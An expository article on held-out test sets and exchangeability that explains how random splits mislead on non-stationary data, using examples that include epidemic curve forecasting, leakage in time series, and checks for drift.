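# Held-out test sets and exchangeability: how to evaluate predictors on non-stationary sequences

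## What a held-out score promises and what it assumes

A predictor is any rule that uses what is known about a case to guess something unknown about it. Examples include a spam filter, a weather model, and a doctor's rule of thumb for who will need surgery. Evaluating a predictor means estimating how well it will do on future cases. Statisticians and machine learning researchers mostly do this with a held-out test set. They set aside part of their data, build the predictor from the rest, and then score the finished predictor once on the part they set aside. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, writes that machine learning depends on this "one simple trick".

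*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) traces what may be the first train-test split to about 1960. Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky, at Bell Labs, had collected 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people. Highleyman mailed the data on punch cards to Woody Bledsoe at Sandia Labs, who was defending his own recognition method. Bledsoe fitted the method to the characters of 40 writers and tested it on those of the other 10, where it got about 60% wrong.

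Bledsoe split his data by writer, so no one's handwriting appeared in both the training and test sets. This split suits a machine that has to read the handwriting of people it was not fitted to. If he had shuffled the 1,800 characters before splitting them, nearly every writer would have appeared in both sets, and his score would have measured the easier task of reading new characters by writers the method had already been fitted to.

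A held-out score is a good guide to later performance if the test cases and the later cases are exchangeable, which means, roughly, that their order carries no information. This is plausible for handwriting samples from strangers, but often not for prices, slang or spammers' habits, because the process that generates the data changes over time. Randomly splitting such a non-stationary sequence into training and test sets can give a badly misleading score.

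### Loss, risk and the held-out average

A loss measures how bad a prediction was once the outcome is known. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a predictor is its expected loss on a new case from a given distribution, so under zero-one loss the risk is the probability of a mistake. We can't compute the risk directly because we don't know the distribution. We have only a finite sample, and the average loss over that sample is the empirical risk.

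Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing, from a fixed family of predictors, the one with the lowest average loss on the training data. Hardt and Recht point out the tautology that the risk equals the empirical risk plus the difference between the two. Minimising the empirical risk does not guarantee that this difference is small. A lookup table that stores every training case and its answer has an empirical risk of zero but may be useless on new cases.

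*A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) defines hold-out evaluation as training on one part of the data and averaging the loss over the rest. The score therefore belongs to a predictor trained on only part of the data. If the evaluator then retrains on all the data before using the predictor, the score is usually a little pessimistic about the retrained version.

### I.i.d., exchangeable, stationary

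Textbooks justify the held-out average by assuming that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each case is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Two weaker conditions matter just as much here, and people often confuse them with i.i.d. or with each other.

Data are exchangeable if their joint probability is the same in every order. Hutter (2022), in *Testing Independence of Exchangeable Random Variables*, uses a deck of cards to show how this differs from independence. When a shuffled deck is dealt out, every ordering of the 52 cards is equally likely, so the deal is exchangeable. The cards are not independent, because a player who has seen 51 of them can name the last. Even halfway through the deck, the player has good evidence that the draws are not independent, because 26 independent draws from the 52 faces would have under a 0.2% chance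 of containing no repeats.

A process is stationary if its statistical behaviour does not change with time, though neighbouring values may still depend on each other. Suppose each day's weather is the same as the day before with probability 0.9, and the first day is equally likely to be wet or dry. Every day, taken alone, is then wet with probability one half, so the series is stationary. But the sequence wet, wet, dry, dry has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 4%, while wet, dry, wet, dry has probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.05%. The series is not exchangeable, because the second ordering of the same four days is 81 times less likely than the first.

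I.i.d. data are always exchangeable and exchangeable data are always stationary. The deck and the weather show that neither implication runs backwards.

### Why the average test loss predicts the next loss

A held-out score is the mean loss of a fixed, trained predictor on m test cases. Suppose that, given the trained predictor, these cases and the next case it will meet in use are exchangeable. Then swapping any test case with the next case leaves the joint distribution of all m + 1 cases unchanged, so the loss on each test case has the same distribution, and therefore the same expected value, as the loss on the next case. The mean test loss has that expected value too.

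The argument doesn't assume independence, a particular distribution, or anything about how the predictor works, so held-out testing works as well for a huge neural network as for a straight line. It doesn't need full exchangeability either, only that the test cases and the next case have equal expected losses. Full exchangeability also limits how likely the next loss is to exceed all the test losses. With 99 test cases, for example, the next loss is no more likely than any of the others to be the largest of the hundred, so the chance that it exceeds every test loss is at most 1%. Conformal prediction, a family of methods for putting error margins on individual predictions, relies on this property.

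The words "given the trained predictor" matter because, even if the training cases are exchangeable with the next case before training, they are not afterward, since ERM picked the predictor for doing well on them. The same thing happens to a test set that an evaluator consults repeatedly. In an example from Hardt and Recht, an evaluator generates k predictors that guess at random on a yes-or-no question, scores them all on the same n test cases, keeps those that beat 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The combined predictor still has a true error of one half, but its measured error falls below one half by a margin of order √(k/n). This is why the definition of a held-out set includes the word "once".

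In practice, reuse has done less damage than this worst case allows. Researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard labelled image collections, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and re-scored many published models. Every model did substantially worse on the new images. But models that scored higher on the old test set also scored higher on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 the most accurate models lost the least. If overuse of the old test set were the main cause, we would expect the opposite, because researchers had had more time to adapt the newer models to it. The more likely cause is a slight difference between the old and new images, which means the two samples were not exchangeable despite the effort to make them alike.

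### What independence adds

The symmetry argument is about expected errors, before anyone sees the test results. Suppose a predictor that always says "red" is tested on the first 26 cards of the deck, and 20 of them are red. Its measured error is 23%. The other half of the deck must then hold 20 black cards, so the chance of an error on the next card is 77%. Over many shuffles, the test error and the next error both average one half, so the symmetry argument still holds, but in this deal the low test error is misleading.

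Independence rules this out. If the cases are independent draws, the next case does not depend on the test results, and the measured average settles close to the risk as the test set grows. Hoeffding's inequality, proved in 1963, bounds the probability of a large gap between the two. For one fixed predictor with losses between 0 and 1, the probability that the average over n independent cases misses the risk by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²), in the form that Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) derive in their lecture notes.

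Suppose a predictor gets 10% of 1,000 i.i.d. test cases wrong. Setting the bound equal to 5% and solving for ε gives √(ln 40 / 2,000), or about 0.043. So with 95% confidence, the true error rate is within 4.3 percentage points of the measured one, between 5.7% and 14.3%. Halving that margin takes four times as many cases. The bound is conservative because it holds for every possible distribution of losses. The usual normal approximation, which takes the low error rate into account, gives about ±1.9 points. Neither margin depends on the predictor's complexity.

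The n in the formula is the number of independent cases, which can be much smaller than the number of rows in a file. Suppose the 1,000 cases are readings from ten patients, a hundred each, and the predictor tends to get all of one patient's readings right or all of them wrong. There are then effectively ten cases, and the same formula gives a margin of ±43 points. The average is still right in expectation, but it is too imprecise to be of much use.

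An evaluator who assumes that an infinite stream is exchangeable doesn't have to assume independence as well. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian probabilist, proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had first picked a distribution at random and then drawn every item independently from it. Laplace's rule, for example, puts the probability of another success, after s successes in t trials, at (s + 1)/(t + 2). Two successes and a failure then have probability 1/12 in any order, so the sequence is exchangeable, although each result changes the probability of the next. It behaves like tosses of a coin whose bias was picked uniformly between 0 and 1 and then fixed. Given the bias, the tosses are independent, so Hoeffding's bound applies again, now to the risk under whichever distribution was picked. The theorem doesn't cover the deck, which runs out after 52 cards. Exchangeability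 is a strong assumption for an endless stream, because it implies that a single distribution, even if unknown, underlies all past and future items.

### Old training data, new test cases

Courses usually state the i.i.d. assumption once but use it for two tasks, which lecture slides from the Czech Technical University (2021) treat separately. Evaluation estimates the risk of a given predictor from a test set, while learning uses a training set to look for a predictor with low risk. Each task has its own sampling assumption. One assumption can fail while the other holds, but this is easy to miss because both samples in the slides come from the same distribution.

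ERM yields a good predictor only if the training data resemble the cases to come. However the predictor was made, its test average is a sound estimate of future performance if the *test* cases resemble the cases to come. For example, suppose a company fitted a spam filter to its 2019 mail and never updated it. An engineer draws 1,000 messages at random from this week's mail, labels them by hand, and finds that the filter gets 30% wrong. The filter is bad, quite possibly because its training data are old, but the estimate and its margin of 4.3 points are still sound. If the engineer instead retrains the filter on this week's mail and scores it on messages from 2019, the filter may be good, but the score is not a sound estimate of its error on current mail.

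When data are changing and labels are expensive, the first few hundred fresh labels may be more useful in the test set than in the training set. The resulting estimate applies to the population the engineer sampled from, this week's mail, and to next month's mail only if it is similar.

ERM can work even when neighbouring cases are dependent. *Empirical Risk Minimization for Time Series* (Brownlees and Llorens-Terrazas, 2021) studies one-step-ahead forecasts of stationary series in which the influence of the past fades quickly. It proves that, as the series gets longer, the performance of the rule ERM selects approaches the best that any rule in the family can attain. I.i.d. training data are therefore sufficient for ERM but not necessary. The proof relies heavily on stationarity, which a process that changes its behaviour lacks.

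### What shuffling does and does not make exchangeable

Most evaluators can't sample from the future, so they shuffle the data they have and split them into training and test sets. Hutter notes that a perfect shuffle makes data from any source exchangeable. After a random split, swapping the training half and the test half would not change any probability. The test score is then a fair estimate of the loss on one more case *from the same pool*.

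A held-out score from a random split describes the pool of cases that was split, and later cases were never in that pool. Suppose demand for a product is 1 unit on the first day, 2 on the second, and so on up to 100 on the hundredth. An analyst shuffles the days, trains on half of them, and predicts the average of the training values for every day. That average will be about 50, and the mean absolute error on the held-out days will be about 25. If demand keeps rising at the same rate, the prediction will be off by about 50 on day 101 and by several hundred a year later. The held-out error of 25 is correct for days 1 to 100. More data from those days would make the estimate more precise but no closer to the error on day 101.

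The same thing happens in space. *Consistent Validation for Predictive Methods in Spatial Settings* (2024) proves that if a predictor's risk varies from place to place, there are places for which the held-out average does not converge to the right value, however densely the observations fill the map. In one of its examples, the quantity to predict is the position on a line from 0 to 1, and the predictor always predicts 0. The predictor is nearly right near 0 and off by 1 at the far end. The held-out average can go to 0 while the risk at the far end stays at 1, because the average is the same number whichever place the evaluator wants to know about. The same holds for time if dates replace places.

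MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that machine learning researchers have used since 1998, shows how shuffling data can change what a test score measures. Hardt and Recht recount that in the original government data, the training digits came from US Census Bureau employees and the test digits from high school students. The creators of MNIST mixed the two sources before splitting them again, which made the training and test sets alike and the benchmark well behaved. The original split measured how well a method trained on the employees' digits could read the students' digits, which is much closer to what a user would want to know about a third group of writers. The new split measures performance on more digits from the same two groups.

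### When there is only one sequence

So far, the score has measured performance on some distribution, or at least some population. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, ask what happens to held-out testing without one. They list the assumptions behind ERM: a fixed but unknown distribution generates the inputs and outcomes, the goal is a function with the lowest expected loss under that distribution, and the training and validation data are i.i.d. samples from it. (Validation data are held-out data that a researcher uses to choose between models.) Without the first assumption, the second has no meaning, because an expected loss is defined with respect to a distribution.

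The extreme case is an individual sequence, a specific series of observations in a fixed order, with no assumption that a random process produced them. Bornschein and colleagues argue that for such a sequence, creating a training and a validation split "is not clearly defined". Whoever makes the split has to decide which observations count as alike, and the sequence alone does not determine that.

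In the demand example, the error depends heavily on which days are held out. Holding out a random half gives an error of about 25, holding out the last ten days gives 50, and holding out only days 50 and 51 gives 0.5, because the average of the other days happens to fall right between the values for those two. The data and the forecasting rule are the same each time, and the arithmetic is correct. Anyone who knows that demand is climbing will trust the 50, but that knowledge comes from the order of the data, which a random split discards.

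Two years later, Bornschein, Li and Rannen-Triki (2024) made the point more strongly in an appendix to *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning*. They write that non-stationary data make it ambiguous what a model should optimise and how to pick the best one, and that in general "the whole notion of a test *set* becomes nonsensical". They stress the word "set" because a set has no order, so treating held-out cases as a set already treats them as exchangeable, and the problem may have no symmetry that justifies this. They suggest that in such cases people might do better to drop test sets altogether and score each item just before the model learns from it.

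"Nonsensical" seems too strong as a general verdict. The engineer with 1,000 of this week's messages has non-stationary data but a sensible test set, because she can sample at random from a population, this week's mail. The argument is much harder to answer when nobody can draw such a sample, as with a single economy, climate, or history of a language. Any split then reflects a belief about which parts of the past the future will resemble, and the score is only as good as that belief. Scoring each item in turn avoids the choice of split, because the data are already ordered, and it gives a well-defined number even for an individual sequence. However, that number also measures performance only on items that have already arrived.

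## Interpolation and extrapolation: the example of an epidemic

Interpolation means predicting between observed points, and extrapolation means predicting beyond the last one. When an analyst splits a time series at random, nearly every held-out day falls between two training days, so the test score measures interpolation, whereas a forecaster has to extrapolate. Early in an epidemic, a model with an almost perfect held-out score can be wrong about the outcome by a factor of ten.

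### Two epidemics that look alike for twenty days

The logistic curve is the simplest model of growth with a limit. If C is the number of cases so far, C grows by r × C × (1 − C/K) per day, where r is the early growth rate and K is the final size of the epidemic. While C is much smaller than K, the last factor is close to 1 and growth is exponential. As C approaches K, that factor shrinks to zero and the epidemic stops. An epidemic that starts with 10 cases has K / (1 + (K/10 − 1) × e^(−rt)) cases on day t.

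Suppose two epidemics start at 10 cases and grow at a rate of 0.2 a day, which doubles the count about every three and a half days. One levels off at 10,000 cases and the other at 100,000. The last column of the table shows exponential growth at the same rate with no limit.

| Day | Final size 10,000 | Final size 100,000 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73 | 74 | 74 |
| 20 | 518 | 543 | 546 |
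| 30 | 2,877 | 3,878 | 4,034 |
| 40 | 7,490 | 22,966 | 29,810 |
| 60 | 9,939 | 94,212 | 1,627,548 |

Suppose the larger epidemic is the real one, and on day 20 an analyst must choose between the two logistic curves. She holds out a quarter of the days at random and tests both curves on them. If the health service counts every case, the 100,000 curve is exactly right. The 10,000 curve is too low by 0.02% on day 1, by 4.6% on day 20, and by 1.2% on average. Each day is equally likely to be held out, so the expected test error of the 10,000 curve is also 1.2%. No health service counts cases that accurately, so in practice the test can't distinguish the curves. By day 60, the 10,000 curve is too low by 89%, or 84,000 cases.

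Real counts also vary by chance. On day 20 the smaller epidemic produces about 90 new cases and the larger one about 98. If daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, a count that averages 94 typically differs from that average by about 10, which is more than the difference between the epidemics. Suppose the analyst knew the starting count and the growth rate exactly, and had only to choose between the two final sizes. With the best possible test, the analyst would choose correctly about 73% of the time using all 20 days and about 61% of the time using five randomly held-out days, compared with 50% for random guessing.

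In practice she would also have to estimate the growth rate, and a small change in that rate can hide most of the difference between the two epidemics. If the larger epidemic grew at 0.1976 a day instead of 0.2, it would also reach 518 cases on day 20, and it would stay within 2% of the smaller epidemic on every earlier day.

A flexible smoother, which draws a curve through neighbouring points without any theory of epidemics, would also pass this test easily. To fill in day 12 of the larger epidemic, it might multiply the counts for days 11 and 13 and take the square root. This gives 110.12 cases, which is right to within a hundredth of a case, while the 10,000 curve gives 109.14. But the smoother does not include a final size. If the analyst extends its last slope to day 60, she gets about 1.6 million cases. So three methods score very well on the held-out days, but their forecasts for day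 60 range from 10,000 to 1.6 million.

A time-ordered split would help only a little here. On days 16 to 20 the 10,000 curve is off by 3.2% on average, which is still less than ordinary reporting error.

### Why early counts reveal so little about the final size

The final size affects the logistic curve only through the ratio C/K. On day 20 this ratio is about 5% in the smaller epidemic and 0.5% in the larger, so the growth rates are 0.190 and 0.199 a day. Estimating K from these data means measuring a slowdown of about 5% or less in a growth rate that is itself uncertain. *Logistic equation and COVID-19* (2020) concludes that forecasters can estimate the maximum only once the counts have visibly left the exponential curve, by which time many people are already ill.

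A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect, noise-free data would determine its value, and practically identifiable if the short, noisy record actually available is enough to do so. Liyanage, Chowell and colleagues (2025), in *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting*, showed that new-case counts structurally identify the final size in a generalised logistic model, which has an extra exponent to allow for slower-than-exponential growth. In principle, then, exact counts from the first 20 days would be enough to tell the two epidemics apart, but the counts available in practice are few and noisy.

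In *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) measured how many days of data it takes to overcome this obstacle. They simulated an epidemic from the generalised logistic model with a final size of 20,000 and a growth rate of 0.16, and added random noise to the daily counts. They then fitted the same model to the first 20 days, the first 30, and so on up to 90, and calculated a 95% confidence interval for each parameter. They repeated this 500 times. They could estimate the growth rate precisely before the epidemic peaked. For the final size, the upper end of the interval was typically at least ten times the lower end until the fit covered about 50 to 60 days, near or past the peak. With noisier counts, the interval could widen as the curve began to bend, then shrink sharply once the fit included days after the peak.

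These conditions were favourable because the fitted model was the one that had generated the data. When Karami and colleagues turned to daily records of the 1918 influenza epidemic in San Francisco, they restricted the final size to between 28,310 and 30,000. They based this range on the epidemic's known total, which nobody forecasting in the middle of the epidemic could have had.

More testing early on does not solve the problem either. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne, 2023) studies the SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people. Infectious people infect susceptible ones at one rate and recover at another. The paper simulates daily test results and calculates how much an analyst could expect to learn from them as the outbreak goes on. Estimates of the initial growth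 rate and the timing of the peak improved quickly, while estimates of the final size often stayed poor. Taking 40 observations instead of 10 before the peak made little difference.

Early data mostly show how fast infections are growing, and many different epidemics grow equally fast at first. In the SIR model, the early growth rate is the transmission rate minus the recovery rate, so the basic reproduction number (the average number of people whom one case infects when everyone is susceptible) equals 1 plus the growth rate times the average infectious period. *Post-death Transmission of Ebola* (2014) uses this to construct three epidemics with reproduction numbers of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 that fit the same early data equally well but end at different sizes. At a growth rate of 0.2 a day, these reproduction numbers would correspond to infectious periods of 2.5, 5 and 7.5 days. In the standard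 SIR model, the epidemics would eventually infect about 58%, 80% and 89% of the population.

Forecasters have had the same difficulty in real outbreaks. According to *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, the estimated final size of the 2015–2016 Zika epidemic in Brazil settled only when the data ran slightly past the turning point, the day new cases peak. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted growth curves to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto and could detect turning points only 5 to 10 days after they happened. One of these turning points marked the start of a second wave, which a single logistic curve cannot produce.

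### What changes while an epidemic runs

In a logistic epidemic the growth rate falls from day to day, so the series is non-stationary even if nothing outside it changes. The standard explanation for the slowdown is depletion of susceptible people. As more people become immune, an infectious person meets fewer who can still catch the disease. Infections cause this depletion, so a model can include it.

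Most other changes come from outside the case series. People stay at home when they are frightened, and later tire of it. Governments close schools and reopen them. A new variant may spread faster than the one it replaces. *Modelling the COVID-19 Virus Evolution with Incremental Machine Learning* (Suárez-Cetrulo, Kumar and Miralles-Pechuán, 2021) lists lockdown fatigue and new strains among the influences whose effects are very hard to calculate, and calls pandemic curves non-stationary by nature.

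The measurements change as well. If laboratories double their testing, reported cases can rise while infections stay level. Death counts can also be affected, even though deaths should be easier to count. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (Chin, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared several sources of daily COVID-19 deaths in New York State. From 7 May 2020, *The New York Times* counted probable as well as confirmed cases, and its series jumped. Another source showed a negative number of deaths for 19 April after correcting earlier errors.

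Policy can affect whether an epidemic peaks early or only after it has infected much of the population. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) adds confinement to the SIR model. Susceptible people enter confinement at rate q and leave it at rate p, which eventually multiplies the reproduction number by p/(p + q). If the result is below 1, infections start to fall. If it is above 1, growth slows for a while and then becomes exponential again, at a lower rate. The case curve bends in both situations, so a bend is not evidence that the lockdown will succeed.

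They fitted this model to Spain's active cases up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks into the national lockdown. It matched the past well, but the futures compatible with the data ranged from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. The model gave only a 26% probability that confinement would bring the epidemic to a peak. Spain tightened its restrictions on 30 March, and cases peaked around 18 April. The forecast assumed that the earlier measures would stay unchanged, so the peak doesn't show that the 26% was wrong.

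Better data would not have removed the uncertainty. Castro and colleagues also generated noise-free data from the model and fitted the model to the growing phase alone. A wide range of futures was still consistent with the data. Confinement was bound to fail with the parameters they had chosen, but the fit gave it a 3% chance of success.

### Mechanistic models and fitted curves

A mechanistic model, such as SIR, describes the process that produces the cases. Curve fitting uses a formula whose shape resembles the data, and the formula need not refer to infection. The logistic curve is the exact solution of a model in which infectious people never recover, but forecasters often use it simply because cumulative case counts tend to be S-shaped.

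Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, discusses an extreme case of curve fitting in StatsChat's *Prediction is hard* (2020). In early May 2020 the White House Council of Economic Advisers publicised a "cubic model" of daily COVID-19 deaths in the United States. With t as the day of the year, the formula was

log(deaths + 0.5) = −0.0000393t³ + 0.00804t² − 0.329t − 0.865

This curve peaks at about 2,800 deaths a day around 20 April. Continued forward, it drops below 100 a day by 15 May and reaches zero before the end of the month. Continued backward, it gives more than 30 million deaths on 1 December 2019. Nobody would believe the backward figure, and Lumley argues that the forward one is not much more believable, because the fitting procedure does not depend on the direction of time. A random split of the days in March and April would have exposed neither problem.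 Far more Americans died of COVID-19 after that May than before it.

The main advantage of a mechanistic model in extrapolation is that its parameters describe things outside the case series. Clinical studies can measure how long people stay infectious, for example, and a forecaster can lower the contact rate in the model to see what a lockdown might do, which isn't possible with a fitted curve because it has no contact rate. Castro and colleagues add that common growth curves, including the generalised logistic, cannot reproduce plateaus that last for months, as Spain's did in 2020, or an epidemic that slows without stopping.

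A mechanistic model, however, requires many assumptions, any of which may be wrong. Suárez-Cetrulo and colleagues point out that a series of reported cases already contains the combined effect of influences that nobody knows how to measure separately, and that small details can spoil a model that tries to represent them all. For similar reasons, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington chose a statistical model in March 2020. Most forecasters at the time used SEIR models, which add to SIR a group of people who are infected but not yet infectious. *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* reports that these models generally projected that most of the population would be infected unless governments acted, and that most of the models could not predict a peak or account for changes in behaviour. IHME instead fitted curves that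 drew on the course of the epidemic in places the virus had reached earlier.

IHME's forecasts came up at White House press conferences. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared the model's next-day predictions of deaths in each state with the deaths that Johns Hopkins University reported. A sound 95% interval should miss about 5% of the time. On the four days from 30 March to 2 April, reported deaths fell outside the interval in 73%, 67%, 76% and 51% of states. After IHME revised the model in April, the intervals contained many more of the outcomes, but mostly because they were much wider, and the central predictions did not improve. A further revision in early May narrowed the intervals, and next-day coverage fell to 45%.

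The errors mattered most for hospitals. Chin and colleagues looked at IHME's forecasts of the number of intensive-care beds in use in New York. The forecasts made between 25 and 31 March for 1 April were far too high, and every interval missed the true value, although the intervals were 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide. By the third week of April the model was predicting too few beds, and late that month it forecast that by mid-May no COVID-19 patients would need intensive care.

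This record is bad, but it does not settle the argument in favour of mechanisms. Suárez-Cetrulo and colleagues credit IHME with predicting the timing of the peak in the United States quite accurately. Chin and colleagues tested three other models' death forecasts alongside it, and none stood out. Across the four, only 10.2% of predictions came within 10% of the number of deaths in the data used to train the model. (Forecast hubs, which collect predictions from many teams before the outcomes exist, make comparisons like this easier.)

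Mechanistic models also failed when conditions changed. *The impact of long-term non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 epidemic dynamics and control* describes a model that its developers refitted weekly to data on deaths. It tended to predict too few deaths in early and mid-April 2020 and again from mid-May. Its June forecasts, which assumed that existing restrictions would stay in place, had the epidemic fading out by the end of the month. According to *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, different models' forecasts in many places largely agreed about June to August 2020 but diverged over the following winter, because some included a seasonal rise in deaths and others a continued slow decline.

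A mechanistic model may not fit well even after the outbreak has ended. The 1978 influenza outbreak at an English boarding school has long been a standard example for modellers because it took place in a small, closed population. Yet Avilov, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *The 1978 English boarding school influenza outbreak* that earlier work had failed to fit classic SEIR models to it satisfactorily. In a talk abstract titled *Modeling for a purpose*, Michael Li of the University of Alberta used the same outbreak to argue that simple models are better suited to prediction and that modellers should check them on data they did not use for fitting.

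Chance also limits forecasts of outbreaks that are too weak to sustain themselves. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* calculates that, even if a forecaster knows the transmission and removal rates exactly, the standard deviation of the final size exceeds its mean unless infectious people leave circulation at least about 2.4 times as fast as they infect others.

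Unlike a fitted curve, a mechanistic model can be used to predict what would happen under a different policy. A fitted curve may predict next week's cases just as well if conditions don't change, and it takes much less effort. Before the peak, neither model's estimate of the final size deserves much trust unless it comes with a wide range of outcomes. A random split doesn't help in choosing between them because it scores them on weeks in which both already match the data.

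### Copying the neighbouring day

The same fault appears in any series whose neighbouring values are alike. Machine learning researchers call it leakage, because information that would not be available at the time of prediction gets into the training data. If an analyst puts a random 75% of days in the training set, there is about a 94% chance that the set includes at least one of the days next to a given held-out day. The model can then predict the held-out day well by repeating the value of its neighbour.

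Leakage can make even an unforecastable series look predictable. Suppose a series starts at 0 and rises or falls by 1 each day for 1,000 days, depending on a coin toss. If a quarter of the days are held out at random and each is estimated from the nearest training days on either side, the estimate will usually be within 1 of the true value, while the series as a whole varies over a much wider range.

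Analysts often summarise such results with R², which is 1 minus the model's squared error divided by the squared error of always predicting the test-set average. A perfect model scores 1, a model that does no better than the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Here R² will typically be above 0.99, even though the next day's value is equally likely to rise or fall.

Inria's *Non i.i.d. data*, an exercise from a scikit-learn course, shows this with real share prices. A decision tree predicts Chevron's share price from the same day's prices of four other energy companies. Such a tree can store its training examples almost exactly and, according to the course, should overfit. With shuffled data, its R² averages 0.95 over repeated splits and is 0.83 on one split. When the tree is trained on the first 75% of the period and tested on the rest, R² falls to −2.18, so its squared error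 is more than three times that of always predicting the test-set average.

The tree's inputs don't include the date or Chevron's earlier prices. But if Monday is in the training set and the four other prices are nearly the same on Tuesday, the tree returns Monday's Chevron price, which is close to Tuesday's. For the last quarter of the period, the training set contains no neighbouring days.

Part of a drop like this can come from how R² is calculated. R² divides the squared error by the variation in the test data, and test days from a single stretch of time often vary less than days scattered over the whole record, so the same error in dollars lowers R² more. A fairer check is to compare the model with a simple rule on the same test days.

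Stanford's *Validation beyond the random split*, a chapter of course notes, does this with monthly US retail sales from before 2020. It fits three linear models and scores them on a random 20% of months, then trains them on the years before 2013 and scores them on the years from 2013 onward. The simple rule predicts that each month's sales will equal those of the same month a year earlier.

| Model | R², random split | R², later years | Average error, later years |
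|---|---|---|---|
| Recent months' sales | 0.907 | 0.378 | $27.2 billion |
| Straight-line trend | 0.933 | 0.446 | $26.1 billion |
| Yearly cycle and last year's value | 0.975 | 0.936 | $9.3 billion |
| Same month last year | – | 0.847 | $15.9 billion |

All three models score very well on the random split. In the later years, two of them predict less accurately than a rule with no fitted parameters. The model with the yearly cycle still does well because its main input, sales in the same month a year earlier, remains a good predictor as sales grow.

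Comparing a model with a simple rule is also worthwhile when there is no leakage. Stanford opens the chapter with an air-quality model that has an R² of 0.66 on its test set but is no more accurate than repeating yesterday's value. The worked example uses the daily Air Quality Index for Los Angeles, with 2021 and 2022 for training and 2023 for testing. The model's inputs are yesterday's index, two recent averages and the day of the year. Its average error is 16.4 points, compared with 16.1 for repeating yesterday's index. A method that could choose among 13 past values and averages had an error of 16.2, the same as a model fitted to yesterday's value alone.

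An R² of 0.66 may not show forecasting skill in a series whose neighbouring days are alike, because repeating yesterday's value can give a similar score. To tell how much the model adds, an evaluator has to score that rule on the same days.

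## Checking whether the order of the data matters

A plot of the demand series is enough to show that its order matters. But most data sets have dozens of columns and no obvious trend, so an evaluator has to test whether order matters. It makes sense to start with the easiest checks.

### Comparing a random split with a chronological one

The evaluator trains and scores the predictor twice, once on a random split and once on a chronological split, which puts the earliest cases in the training set and the latest in the test set. Both splits should have the same training and test sizes, because a smaller training set by itself raises the error. If the data are exchangeable, the chronological split is as good as any other, and the two scores should differ only by chance. In the demand example, the error on the chronological split is twice the error on the random split.

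To find out how large a gap chance can produce, the evaluator can repeat the random split many times. With 199 random splits, the chance that the chronological split has the highest loss of all 200 is at most 0.5% if the data are exchangeable. *Concept Drift Detection Through Resampling* (Harel, Crammer and colleagues, 2014) applies this idea to data that keep arriving. Its procedure compares the loss on the newest window of cases with the losses on random splits of the same data. If the difference is unremarkable, it adds the window to the training data; otherwise it drops the old data and starts again. The user can have it ignore changes below a chosen size. The main drawback is that the predictor has to be retrained for every split.

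The choice of split can also change which model looks best. *TabReD* (2024), a benchmark of industrial prediction tasks such as estimating delivery times, scores four models on three time-ordered splits and three random splits of the same sizes. Overall, the random splits overestimated performance. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, also had a smaller lead over neural networks on several data sets when the test cases came later than the training cases.

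The two scores can agree even when the data have changed, because the later cases may be easier. On the benchmark's loan-default data set, the models' errors fell over time although the data were drifting away from the training set. A model trained on recent loans would have done even better.

Conversely, random and chronological splits can give different scores even when the process has not changed. In the weather series, each day is the same as the day before with probability 0.9. After a random split, a rule that copies the nearest training day is right about 90% of the time. After a chronological split, the nearest training day is always the last one, so three weeks later the rule is right only about half the time.

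### Telling early cases from late ones

The next check tests for a change in the data without using the predictor. The evaluator removes dates and anything that counts upward, such as customer numbers, then labels the first half of the cases "early" and the second half "late". After mixing the cases, the evaluator trains a classifier on some to guess the label and scores it on the rest. If the data are exchangeable, the classifier should get about 50% right. On 1,000 held-out cases, it would reach 54% by chance less than 1% of the time.

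This check can run on the inputs alone, before anyone knows the outcomes, and the inputs the classifier relies on show what has changed. But with inputs alone it can't detect a change in how outcomes depend on the inputs. If users start to regard a newsletter they once welcomed as spam, the messages look the same as before. Adding the outcome to the classifier's inputs, once it is known, lets the check detect such changes.

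The accuracy of the best possible classifier also limits how much a fixed predictor's error rate can change between the two periods. That accuracy is 1/2 + d/2, where d is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event in the two periods. A mistake by the predictor is such an event, so its error rates in the two periods can't differ by more than d. If the best possible accuracy were 52% for a classifier that sees the outcomes as well as the inputs, the error rates would be within 4 percentage points of each other. A real classifier gives only a lower estimate of the best possible accuracy, so a result near 50% may just mean that the classifier is weak.

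A high accuracy, on the other hand, doesn't mean that the predictor has got worse. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, gives an extreme example with two correlated quantities, x and y. Both start with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the best forecast of y is x/2. Then the average of x jumps to 20 and the average of y to 10. A classifier could separate early from late cases almost perfectly, yet x/2 is still the best forecast and its errors are no larger. If both averages move to 2 instead, the best classifier gets only about 88% right, but the forecast x/2 is now too low by 1 on average. (The forecaster in this example knows the true rule. A model fitted to values of x near 0 would have to extrapolate to 20 and might do badly.)

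Harel and colleagues make a similar point about a damaged sensor whose readings have little to do with the outcome. Retraining because of the damage would needlessly throw away useful data, so they monitor the loss instead of the inputs.

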